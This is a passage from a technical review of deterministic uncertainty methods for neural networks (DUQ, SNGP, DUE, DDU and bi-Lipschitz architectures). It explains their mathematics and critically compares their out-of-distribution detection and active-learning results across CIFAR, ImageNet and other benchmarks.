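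The CIFAR-10 comparison used the same guaranteed factors for BiLipNet and SNGP. At c = 0.35, where the distortion of each group of four blocks is at most 18.6, BiLipNet reached 84.5% accuracy and SNGP 62.7%. BiLipNet's accuracy at this setting was also higher than SNGP's at c = 0.95, where the permitted distortion is about 2.3 million. BiLipNet's best result was 86.7%, about nine percentage points below the accuracy Liu and colleagues reported for SNGP without a guarantee. On CIFAR-100, the gap was about 25 points (55.2% against 79.9%). The main comparison covers only accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't show whether the guarantee improves the detection of unfamiliar images. BiLipNet's guaranteed layers also have as many outputs as inputs, so any downsampling has to happen outside them.

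Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, avoid multiplying factors across layers. Their network has two settings, α and β, and its overall factors are α and α + β however many layers it contains. It first learns a convex function G (one that curves upwards everywhere) and then computes its output by solving an optimisation problem:

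f(x) = argmax_y {⟨y, x⟩ − G(y) − ‖y‖²/(2β)} + αx.

The one-dimensional case shows why this works. At the maximum, x = G′(y) + y/β. Because G is convex, G′ never decreases, so increasing y by 1 increases x by at least 1/β. Increasing x by 1 therefore increases y by between 0 and β. Adding αx then puts the slope of f between α and α + β. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, for instance, the network multiplies any distance by a factor between 0.5 and 2.

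The resulting bound is also tight. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi fitted several networks to a function with a sudden jump, where the best fit within the bound is as steep as the bound permits. With the upper bound set to 50, their network's steepness reached 99.9% of it, compared with 32.5% for a network with spectral normalisation and 6.8% for BiLipNet. Their network needs roughly ten times the computation of an ordinary one, because it must solve the optimisation problem for every input. Its basic form can represent only gradients of convex functions.

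Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also tested the design on uncertainty by putting their network inside DUQ, the single-network method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, in place of DUQ's softer constraint on the features. With FashionMNIST as the training set, AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.896 for separating it from MNIST, and from 0.900 to 0.964 for separating it from notMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts. But this experiment used α = 0 and β = 3, so the guaranteed lower factor was zero and the improvement cannot be due to a guarantee against feature collapse.

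## How the main methods turn features into an uncertainty score

After separating unfamiliar inputs from the training data in feature space, a method still has to compute an uncertainty score. DUQ uses the distance between an input's features and the centre of each class. SNGP and DUE put a Gaussian process on top of the features, and DDU fits a probability density to them.

### DUQ: distance to a class centroid

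DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), from van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 paper, is based on the radial basis function network, a 1990s design that classifies an input by its distance to one centre per class. Researchers had mostly abandoned this design for softmax because the centres were unstable and the gradients shrank during training.

For each class c, DUQ has a learned matrix W_c and a centroid e_c with n coordinates. It computes

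K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

which equals 1 when W_c h(x) lies on the centroid and approaches 0 far from it. The predicted class is the one with the largest K_c, and the uncertainty score is 1 − max K_c, in the notation of *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). The length scale σ controls how quickly the score rises. With σ = 0.1, the value in van Amersfoort and colleagues' image experiments, K_c is 0.61 if the coordinates are typically 0.1 away from the centroid's and 0.01 if they are 0.3 away.

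Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, but the K_c values need not. All of them can be close to 0, which means that no known class fits. The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

−Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)],

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Minimising it moves the features of each example towards the correct centroid and away from the rest.

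DUQ updates its centroids with a running average instead of gradient descent. After each minibatch (a small batch of training examples), it moves each centroid slightly towards the average W_c h(x) of that class's examples, usually keeping 99% to 99.9% of the old value. This makes training more stable, but the loss still drives the centroids further apart with every step, so van Amersfoort and colleagues also penalise large weights.

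So far, nothing prevents an unfamiliar input from landing on a centroid. DUQ discourages this with a gradient penalty instead of spectral normalisation:

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)².

The gradient measures how strongly the sum of the K_c values responds to small changes in the input. The two-sided penalty discourages gradients that are too small as well as those that are too large. On the interlocking crescents, a one-sided penalty against large gradients left the model highly confident in some regions outside the training data.

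Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for the two-sided penalty speculative. The sum of the K_c values is a single number, so its gradient at any image is a single direction in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. A network can satisfy the penalty while ignoring small changes in every direction perpendicular to that gradient. The penalty also conflicts with the classification loss. K_c peaks at the centroid, where its gradient is zero, so a training example that fits its class perfectly incurs a penalty of about λ. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

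Liu and colleagues object that a two-sided penalty can push residual blocks towards the identity. In one dimension, if a block x + g(x) has a slope of 1, g must have a slope of 0, so the block can only add a constant to its input. The objection is weaker against DUQ than against a penalty on each block, because DUQ penalises only the gradient of its final output, so some layers can compensate for others.

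Still, DUQ has proved hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 with DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty, and reports that training succeeded after a switch to spectral normalisation and careful tuning. Mukhoti and colleagues also failed to train DUQ on CIFAR-100, but attributed the failure to the yes-or-no loss. Liu and colleagues did train it on CIFAR-100, to 78.5% accuracy, so DUQ seems to be sensitive to its settings rather than unable to handle 100 classes.

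The penalty also removes most of DUQ's speed advantage over an ensemble in training. One epoch (a pass through the training set) took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 without it, compared with 21 for a softmax network and 105 for an ensemble of five. In prediction, DUQ was only 25% slower than a softmax network and about four times faster than the ensemble.

DUQ's score does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. An ambiguous digit might lie halfway between the centroids for 3 and 8, with K_c = 0.3 for both. A picture of a shoe might have K_c = 0.3 for one digit and 0 for the rest. Both inputs get a score of 0.7, although more training data would help only with the shoe.

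### SNGP: a Gaussian process approximated with random features

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process. It treats each class score as an unknown function of the features and assumes that the function's values at two inputs have covariance

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2).

Inputs with similar features therefore get similar scores.

An exact Gaussian process must compare every pair of training inputs. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this produces a matrix with 2.5 billion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of images. When the targets are class labels, the posterior (the distribution over functions after seeing the data) also has no exact formula. SNGP handles these problems with two approximations.

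The first approximation uses random Fourier features. These are D numbers computed from h,

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b),

where W and b are random and stay fixed throughout training. The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution, and those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π.

To see why this helps, take one row w of W, the matching entry b, and two feature vectors whose difference is δ = h − h′. The product formula for cosines gives

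2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·δ) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b).

The second term averages to zero over the random b. In the first term, w·δ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance ‖δ‖², so its cosine averages exp(−‖δ‖²/2), which is k(h, h′). The dot product φ(h)·φ(h′) averages D of these terms, so it approaches k(h, h′) as D grows. With D = 1,024, as in Liu and colleagues' image experiments, the estimate for two inputs with a true similarity of 0 is typically within about 0.03 of 0.

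Each class score is now φ(h)·β_k, where β_k is a vector of D trainable weights, each with a standard normal prior. This replaces a Gaussian process over 50,000 images with a linear model that has 1,024 weights per class.

### The Laplace posterior and the predictive variance

Ordinary training finds the most probable weights, β̂_k, by minimising the cross-entropy loss plus ‖β_k‖²/2 for each class. The Laplace approximation then describes the uncertainty about β_k as a normal distribution centred on β̂_k. The more sharply the loss curves upwards around β̂_k, the narrower this distribution is.

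The curvature has two sources. The term ‖β_k‖²/2 contributes the identity matrix I. For training example i, the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of class k is p_ik(1 − p_ik), where p_ik is the predicted probability of that class. Since the score is φ_i·β_k, the curvature with respect to β_k is p_ik(1 − p_ik) φ_i φ_iᵀ. Adding everything up gives the precision matrix

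P_k = I + Σ_i p_ik(1 − p_ik) φ_i φ_iᵀ,

and its inverse is the covariance of the weights. The predictive variance of the class score at a new input is therefore

v_k(x) = φ(x)ᵀ P_k⁻¹ φ(x).

Each training example increases the precision in the direction of its own φ_i, which lowers the variance for inputs with similar random features. With a single training example, where φ_i·φ_i is about 1, the variance at that input is 1/(1 + p(1 − p)). This is 0.8 when p = 0.5 but 0.99 when p = 0.99, almost the same as the variance of about 1 with no data. About 5,000 examples with p = 0.99 at that input are needed to reduce the variance to 0.02.

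The variance therefore depends on the predicted probabilities of the training examples as well as on distance. An example with p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99, so the variance tends to be lower around training examples that the classifier finds difficult than around an equal number of easy ones. This is reasonable for a measure of uncertainty about the weights, because labels near the decision boundary do more to determine its position, but it makes the variance less useful for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

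### Training and prediction with SNGP

Training adds three operations to the usual procedure:

1. For each minibatch, update the hidden weights and β_k by gradient descent.
2. Apply spectral normalisation to the hidden weights.
3. In the final epoch, add each minibatch's contribution to the precision matrices.
4. After the final epoch, invert the precision matrices.

For a new input, SNGP computes the features φ and, for each class k, the mean score φ·β̂_k and the variance v_k. It then draws several sets of class scores from normal distributions with these means and variances (ten sets in Liu and colleagues' experiments), applies softmax to each set and averages the results. The network runs only once because only the final scores vary between draws.

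The size of v_k depends heavily on the settings. In the experiments, the precision matrix started at 0.001 times the identity instead of the identity, so an input with random features unlike any in the training data gets a variance of around 1,000 instead of 1. With two classes and a single score of mean m and variance v, the averaged probability is approximately 1/(1 + exp(−m/√(1 + πv/8))). For m = 4, the confidence is 98.2% at a variance of 0, 96.7% at a variance of 1 and 55% at a variance of 1,000. The experiments also used a moving average over minibatches instead of the full sum, which changes the scale again. Liu and colleagues warn that these settings can affect the covariance in complicated ways, and they give the exact sum as an alternative.

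Papers also use different scores under the name SNGP. In two-dimensional examples, Liu and colleagues plotted the variance, and observed that a score based on the predicted probability followed the decision boundary more closely. For detecting unfamiliar images, they used the Dempster–Shafer score

u(x) = K / (K + Σ_k exp(g_k(x))),

where K is the number of classes and g_k(x) is the score of class k. This is high when all class scores are low, and the formula does not include the variance. With two classes, the scores (4, 0) and (2, −2) both give a softmax confidence of 98.2%, but u is 0.03 for the first and 0.21 for the second. Mukhoti and colleagues used a third option, the entropy of the averaged softmax output, in their comparisons with SNGP.

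The implementation also weakens the connection with the bi-Lipschitz theory. Before passing the Wide ResNet's features to the Gaussian process, SNGP applies layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector to a fixed mean and spread, and a random projection to 128 dimensions. Layer normalisation gives the same result for h and 10h, so the difference in their lengths is lost. The projection also discards many directions. A lower bound on distances between features therefore no longer applies to the distances that the Gaussian process uses, although Liu and colleagues report that performance was not sensitive to either choice.

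SNGP needs a modest amount of extra memory and computation when there are few classes. Its precision matrices contain about 10 million numbers for ten classes and 105 million for 100. On CIFAR-10, prediction took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten.

### DUE: inducing points instead of random features

A linear model with a fixed number of weights has little uncertainty anywhere if it is trained on enough varied data. Once the training set determines all 1,024 weights precisely, the variance φᵀP_k⁻¹φ is small even in a region with no training examples. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a one-dimensional regression problem that had a gap in its training inputs. SNGP's uncertainty interval in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points. With a million points, all still outside the gap, it was as narrow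 as the interval where there were data.

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) keeps the original kernel k and summarises the training set with a small number of inducing points, which are artificial points in feature space with learned positions. DUE also learns a normal distribution for the values of each class score at these points.

With one inducing point, at distance d from the features of x, the variance is

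v(x) = 1 − (1 − s) exp(−d²),

where s is the learned variance at the inducing point and the length scale is 1. More training data can reduce s, but v(x) still returns to 1 as d increases. In the gap experiment, DUE's uncertainty was similar with 1,000 and a million training points.

Before training, DUE clusters the features of 1,000 random training examples and places the inducing points at the cluster centres. It sets the initial length scale to the average distance between those features. It then trains the network and the Gaussian process together to maximise the evidence lower bound, which is the expected log-probability of the labels minus a penalty for moving the distribution at the inducing points away from the prior.

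For classification, DUE draws 32 sets of class scores, averages their softmax probabilities and uses the entropy of the average. Like SNGP's entropy, this combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For regression, DUE uses the variance directly. DUQ has no regression version because its loss requires classes.

On CIFAR-10, DUE with ten inducing points took 1 minute 47 seconds per epoch, compared with 1 minute 43 seconds for the softmax network. Using 1,000 points did not significantly change accuracy or the average log-probability of the correct labels, but this comparison covered only familiar images. With ten points, DUE's variance measures distance from ten learned centres, so it may be high for an image that resembles a small group of training examples if that group is far from every centre.

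Training a Gaussian process together with its features creates a new incentive for feature collapse. Fitting an exact Gaussian process usually means maximising its marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over all the functions it allows. The log marginal likelihood includes the term −½ log|K + σ²I|, where K is now the matrix of similarities between training inputs and σ² is the noise variance.

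For two training inputs at feature distance d and no noise, the determinant is 1 − exp(−d²). Moving them from a distance of 3 to 0.1 reduces it from 0.9999 to 0.01 and raises the objective by 2.3. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that, without limits on the feature map, the marginal likelihood can grow without bound as training features move together. They argue that DUE faces the same problem because its objective approximates the marginal likelihood. The result concerns training examples, so it doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs collapse too, but it explains why adding a Gaussian process to an unconstrained network is not enough. DUE counters the problem with spectral normalisation and residual connections. It also passes all 640 features to the Gaussian process, whereas an earlier method it builds on compressed them to 25.

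### DDU: a density fitted after training

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) leaves the softmax layer and the training loss unchanged. Mukhoti and colleagues train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then run the training set through it once. For each class c, they compute the mean μ_c and covariance matrix S_c of the features, along with the share π_c of training examples in that class. Together these define a density over the feature space,

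q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, S_c),

where N is the normal density. Fitting one Gaussian per labelled class in this way is called Gaussian discriminant analysis. The epistemic score of a new input is −log q(h(x)), and the aleatoric score is its softmax entropy.

The density needs to be read before the entropy. If the density is low, the input is unfamiliar and the softmax output is unreliable, whatever its entropy. If the density is high, low entropy indicates a clear example of a known class, and high entropy indicates an ambiguous one. Developers can set the density threshold using only the training data.

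Mukhoti and colleagues also make two small changes to the network. In a standard ResNet, when a block halves an image's resolution, the residual path keeps only the top-left pixel of each 2-by-2 patch. DDU averages the four pixels instead, so a change in any of them can affect the output. It also replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

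An earlier method based on Mahalanobis distance (distance measured relative to the spread of the data) used one covariance matrix for all classes. Mukhoti and colleagues found that a separate matrix for each class improved OOD detection, but separate matrices require more data. With 640 features, each matrix has about 205,000 distinct entries. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while CIFAR-100 has only 500. When a class has fewer examples than features, as in CIFAR-100, its covariance matrix has zero variance in some directions, so the Gaussian has no density until someone adjusts the matrix. One way is to add a small constant to the diagonal, but the score in those directions then depends on the constant.

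This problem complicates Mukhoti and colleagues' test of their definition of epistemic uncertainty. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which half the images are deliberately ambiguous. As the training set grew, the density of the test images increased while their softmax entropy stayed about the same, as expected under the definition. However, 1% of Dirty-MNIST provides only about 120 images per class for estimating the covariance of ResNet-18's 512 features. Some log densities were hundreds of trillions below zero, so the increase in density probably came largely from better covariance estimates. Densities from separately trained networks are also hard to compare, because doubling the scale of 512 features reduces every log density by 355 without changing which inputs are familiar.

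### The objective mismatch

The Gaussians in DDU can also classify, since π_c N(z; μ_c, S_c)/q(z) is a probability for class c. It would be simpler to use these probabilities and drop the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues keep both because of what they call an objective mismatch. For any model of features z and labels y,

log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z).

A softmax layer maximises the first term on the right, which rewards accurate class probabilities, and a density estimator maximises the second. Gaussian discriminant analysis maximises their sum, so its solution may not maximise either term on its own.

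Their example has three clusters of points, one per class, with 4% of the labels wrong. To give accurate class probabilities, the Gaussian for class A must put some weight on the cluster for class B, because a few of the points there have the label A. But a Gaussian wide enough to reach that cluster also covers the empty space in between, which makes it a poor description of where the points are. They fitted three models to the same data and measured the average negative log-probability of the labels and of the positions, where lower is better:

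| What the fit maximises | Loss on labels | Loss on positions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of labels given positions | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| Joint probability (one Gaussian per class) | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Probability of positions | not applicable | 4.707 |

A model with one Gaussian per class described the positions almost as well as the dedicated density model. But its class probabilities were noticeably worse, and it assigned almost no aleatoric uncertainty to a point that was ambiguous because of the wrong labels. This supports, at least in this example, DDU's use of feature density for epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty.

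The mismatch between the two objectives comes from features that don't follow one Gaussian per class, which is the usual situation in a trained network. If each class does have a Gaussian distribution, the true model gives both the correct density and the correct class probabilities, even when the classes overlap, so with unlimited data it is optimal for both objectives. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude from their proof that the objectives share an optimum only when the features of different classes are perfectly separated, which overstates how general the mismatch is.

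The same paper argues that neither DUQ nor SNGP can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In principle, one could split the uncertainty in SNGP's random draws into average entropy and disagreement, as with an ensemble, but this would require the covariance between class scores, which SNGP does not model.

### A worked example with one training point

Suppose there is one training point with one feature. For a Gaussian process with no observation noise, the kernel at feature distance d from that point is exp(−d²/2), and the variance is 1 minus its square, or 1 − exp(−d²). DUQ's score with a matching length scale is 1 − exp(−d²/2). A single point isn't enough to estimate the spread of a density, so we assume a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on the training point. Its negative log density is d²/2 + 0.919.

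| Feature distance | DUQ score | Gaussian process variance | Negative log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 5.42 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18.92 |

If an unfamiliar input should be at distance 3 but the network collapses that distance to 0.1, the variance drops from 0.9999 to about 0.01 and the density score from 5.42 to 0.92.

All three scores increase with distance, so in exact arithmetic they rank any set of inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. As a shift gets worse, however, the variance levels off sooner. It is nearly at its maximum by distance 3, while the density score more than triples between distances 3 and 6. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, the variances at distances 5 and 6 both round to exactly 1, so their order is lost. With a longer length scale, the variance would level off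 farther from the data, but it would also differ less between inputs close to the data.

With more training points, the two methods can also rank inputs differently. In the earlier example with training points at −2 and 2, the Gaussian process had a higher variance in the gap than at the points. If half of a class's training features are at each point, the single Gaussian that DDU fits has mean 0 and variance 4, which gives a negative log density of 1.61 at the midpoint and 2.11 at the training points. DDU would therefore assign lower uncertainty to the empty gap than to the training data. Training usually pulls a class's features together, which makes such a wide gap less likely, but a class with two distinct appearances could produce one.

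### What the scores leave out

DDU's density score does not depend on the softmax probabilities. Two photographs of cats with equally familiar features get the same density score, even if the softmax layer gives one a 99% probability of being a cat and the other 51%, with 49% for dog. The second prediction is far more likely to be wrong. DDU's softmax entropy distinguishes the two, but the method has no formula for combining entropy and density into a single ranking. A hospital that wanted a doctor to review the least reliable tenth of predictions would have to decide how much weight to give each score.

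SNGP's variance leaves out uncertainty about the features, because the Laplace approximation covers only the output weights β_k and treats the learned feature map h as known. Yet the training data may support several different feature maps. If every cow in a training set stands on grass, one network may learn to recognise the animal's shape and another the green background. For a cow on a beach, the members of an ensemble containing both networks would disagree. SNGP with the first network's features could place the image close to the training cows and give it a low variance, even though the training data supported the background features equally well.

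DUQ, DUE and DDU each rely on a single learned feature map. For this reason, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this family of methods as unable to represent multi-modal epistemic uncertainty, in which several distinct explanations fit the data. Liu and colleagues (2022) propose using SNGP networks as the members of an ensemble, which restores disagreement between feature maps but requires training several networks.

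## Benchmark tests on datasets the network was not trained on

Researchers have mostly judged these methods by whether uncertainty is higher on an unfamiliar dataset than on a familiar one. In their original papers, SNGP and DDU matched or beat deep ensembles on several of these tests. A larger comparison from November 2026, which covered small images and ImageNet, supports that result only for DDU on small images.

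### Two moons

The simplest separation test uses inputs with only two coordinates, so researchers can plot the uncertainty at every point. In the two moons problem, the classes form interlocking crescents. Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from each crescent and trained a 12-layer residual version of SNGP on them. Its uncertainty was low on the crescents and rose in every direction away from them, much like that of an exact Gaussian process fitted to the coordinates. An ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout both gave high uncertainty near the decision boundary but low uncertainty for a distant cluster of points outside the training data.

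However, the plots show two different quantities. For SNGP and the Gaussian process, Liu and colleagues plotted the variance of the class score. For the ensemble and dropout, they plotted 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of one class. Suppose SNGP has a mean score of 4 and the maximum variance of 1 at a point far from the data. The variance plot shows the highest possible uncertainty there, but the averaged probability is still about 97%, so the other formula gives only about 0.06. With that formula, SNGP's plot follows the decision boundary more closely than its variance plot does.

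A two-dimensional test exposes failures well, because an uncertainty score that stays low in empty parts of the plane is clearly not distance aware. Passing it is weaker evidence that a method will work on images, since straight-line distance is a sensible measure of unfamiliarity in the plane but pixel distance often isn't. The test network also expands its input from 2 dimensions to 128, so it avoids the downsampling that rules out a bi-Lipschitz guarantee for image classifiers.

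### SNGP's results in 2020

For images, Liu and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on two other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of 100 other kinds of object and is much harder to tell apart from CIFAR-10. SNGP had an AUPR of 0.990 on SVHN and 0.905 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.964 and 0.888 for an ensemble of ten networks. SNGP also scored higher than the ensemble when both were trained on CIFAR-100, with 0.923 against 0.888 on SVHN and 0.801 against 0.780 on CIFAR-10.

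The SVHN figures are less impressive than they look because SVHN has 26,032 test images and CIFAR-10 has only 10,000. If the test used all of them and treated SVHN as the positive class, random scores would give an AUPR of 0.72. The ordinary network's 0.781 would then be barely better than guessing, which is surprising because the two datasets are easy to tell apart.

The choice of uncertainty score may explain this. Liu and colleagues used the Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on the overall level of the class scores, for every method. A Gaussian process returns to a mean of zero far from its training data, so in SNGP a low level suggests an unfamiliar input. In an ordinary network, adding the same number to every class score changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so training does not determine the level. The ordinary network might have done much better with softmax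 entropy.

Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP on requests to a chatbot. They trained BERT to recognise 150 kinds of request, then tested it on 1,500 requests that belonged to none of them. SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting these requests to 0.969, from 0.897 with ordinary BERT. Its AUPR was 0.880, compared with 0.862 for the ensemble and 0.757 for ordinary BERT, and it took about a fifth of the ensemble's time per sentence. This is useful evidence for the Gaussian process output layer, but it provides little evidence about combining spectral normalisation with residual connections, because the one layer of BERT that SNGP normalised has no residual connection.

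### DDU's comparison

Mukhoti and colleagues ran a similar test in 2021 but measured AUROC. They added Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs of 200 kinds of object. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over 25 runs, for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
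| DUQ, distance to nearest centroid | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP, entropy of averaged prediction | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU, feature density | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy of averaged prediction | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |
| Ensemble of five, disagreement | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 |

DDU and the ensemble perform about equally well. They differ by 0.13 points on SVHN, less than the reported error on either figure, and each leads on one of the other datasets. This is a good result for DDU because it needs only one network.

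SNGP, by contrast, falls from first place on SVHN in its own paper to below softmax entropy. Part of the apparent drop, from an AUPR of 0.990 to an AUROC of 94.0%, comes from the change of metric. If the uncertainty scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 94% corresponds to an AUPR of about 0.97 on these test sets.

The uncertainty score is a better explanation for the change in the order of the methods than the metric, which was the same for every method in a comparison. Mukhoti and colleagues used the entropy of SNGP's averaged softmax output instead of the Dempster–Shafer score. This discarded the overall level of the class scores, which carries much of SNGP's information about distance. Each group also trained its own networks, and Mukhoti and colleagues computed SNGP's covariance exactly instead of with a moving average. Neither paper tests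 these explanations separately.

Mukhoti and colleagues published a revised conference version in 2023, which added an experiment on labelling every pixel of an image. The CIFAR-10 figures above did not change. On three other architectures, DDU's lead over softmax entropy on SVHN was smaller, at 1.0 to 2.4 points, but DDU still did at least as well as the ensemble.

The revision also shows how much the choice of unfamiliar dataset matters. Replacing DDU's separate covariance matrices with one shared by all classes raised the AUROC on SVHN from 97.86% to 98.41%, but lowered it from 91.34% to 82.90% on CIFAR-100, which contains unfamiliar objects in photographs similar to the training images. Testing only on SVHN would therefore have favoured the shared matrix.

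### ImageNet-O

Results were weaker on larger photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, whose images show objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the 2021 version of their paper, DDU had an AUROC of 59.44% with a ResNet-50 and 63.15% with a Wide ResNet. Softmax entropy was near chance, at 50.65% and 50.44%, and disagreement among an ensemble of three networks reached 55.46% and 57.98%.

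The comparison on ImageNet-O should put softmax entropy at a disadvantage, because the dataset consists of images chosen because an ordinary ResNet-50 had confidently assigned them to a familiar class. DDU's lead over softmax entropy would probably be smaller on images selected in another way.

DDU's figures are higher in the 2023 version, at 71.29% with the ResNet-50 and 73.12% with the Wide ResNet, so the often-quoted range of 59% to 63% is out of date. Even at 73%, DDU rates a random familiar image as more unfamiliar than a random ImageNet-O image in more than a quarter of pairings.

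### Ambiguous inputs and active learning

CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images, so a score that rises for ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones can still do well on the tests above. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, a set of clear and ambiguous digits, to expose this flaw. They trained a spectrally normalised ResNet-18 on it and used FashionMNIST clothing images as the unfamiliar inputs.

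Softmax entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, but for images of clothing it could take almost any value. Feature density separated clothing from digits without overlap, but could not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones. The densities of clothing and digits overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections. These networks also differ from the ResNet-18 in size and depth, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause of the overlap.

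Active learning is a more practical test of whether a network can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. The network starts with a few labelled examples, selects which unlabelled ones a person should label next, and trains again on the larger set. An unfamiliar digit is worth labelling because the network can learn from it, whereas an image halfway between a 3 and an 8 will stay ambiguous however many similar images the person labels.

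Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added five more at a time. When the network could choose only from clear digits, it needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy if it selected by softmax entropy, and DDU needed 160. An ensemble of three needed 155 when it selected by disagreement and 185 when it selected by the entropy of its averaged prediction.

The gap grew when the pool mixed 1,000 clear digits with 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got above about 50%. DDU also clearly beat SNGP and DUQ. The ensemble did well when images were selected by disagreement among its members, but not when they were selected by entropy. This is good evidence that feature density is insensitive to ambiguity between known classes. However, the mixture is extreme, and DDU would have less of an advantage in a pool with fewer ambiguous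 images.

Hofman and colleagues repeated active learning on CIFAR-10 in their 2026 benchmark, which used the *probly* software. They averaged test accuracy over all the rounds of labelling:

| Network | How it chose images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | at random | 79.4% |
| Ordinary | smallest gap between its two most likely classes | 81.5% |
| SNGP | disagreement between random draws | 73.9% |
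| DDU | feature density | 81.4% |
| DDU | softmax entropy | 81.9% |
| DUQ | distance to nearest centroid | 82.4% |
| Ensemble of ten | disagreement | 84.3% |

Choosing images by feature density worked better than choosing them at random, but no better than a simple rule based on an ordinary network's probabilities. The ensemble's lead came mostly from its more accurate predictions, since even with randomly chosen images it matched an ordinary network using that rule. SNGP did worse than an ordinary network with randomly chosen images.

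On two datasets of tables instead of images, the single-network methods sometimes failed badly. On one, choosing by DDU's density gave a mean accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 87.5% for random choice. But these experiments used two-layer networks without residual connections, so they do not test the combination DDU depends on.

### The 2026 benchmark

Hofman and colleagues also compared more than 20 methods on unfamiliar images, running each three times. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the "near" test uses CIFAR-100, and the "far" test averages results on SVHN, MNIST, textures and photographs of places. For ImageNet, the near test averages results on two sets of images of objects that resemble ImageNet's classes, and the far test averages results on textures and photographs of plants and animals. The table gives the AUROC.

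| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not tested | not tested |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

Five years after the original paper, a different group using a different network replicated DDU's result on CIFAR-10, again finding that it performed about as well as an ensemble. On ImageNet, DDU beat the ordinary network on the far test but fell almost ten points behind it on the near test. The near test is arguably more relevant, since a deployed classifier is more likely to be given a photo of an unknown breed of dog than a close-up of a brick wall.

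DDU's poor near result on ImageNet has at least two possible reasons. Hofman and colleagues started these networks from standard ImageNet weights and trained them for another 20 epochs, so the features had largely formed before spectral normalisation began. The covariance estimates are also a problem, as they are on CIFAR-100, because ImageNet has only about 1,281 training images per class, fewer than a ResNet-50's 2,048 features.

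SNGP scored below the ordinary network in all four columns, but this result also depends on the implementation. Hofman and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between 100 random draws of the class scores, rather than by the Dempster–Shafer score or the entropy that Mukhoti and colleagues used. They also started the precision matrix at the identity instead of 0.001 times the identity, which makes the draws for an unfamiliar input differ much less. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence against SNGP as implemented here, but weaker evidence against it with the score and settings its designers chose.

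Changing only the formula for disagreement can affect the results as much as changing the method. When Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with a formula based on squared differences between probabilities, using the same trained SNGP networks, the AUROC for separating ImageNet from textures fell from 75.2% to 57.1%. The same replacement made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

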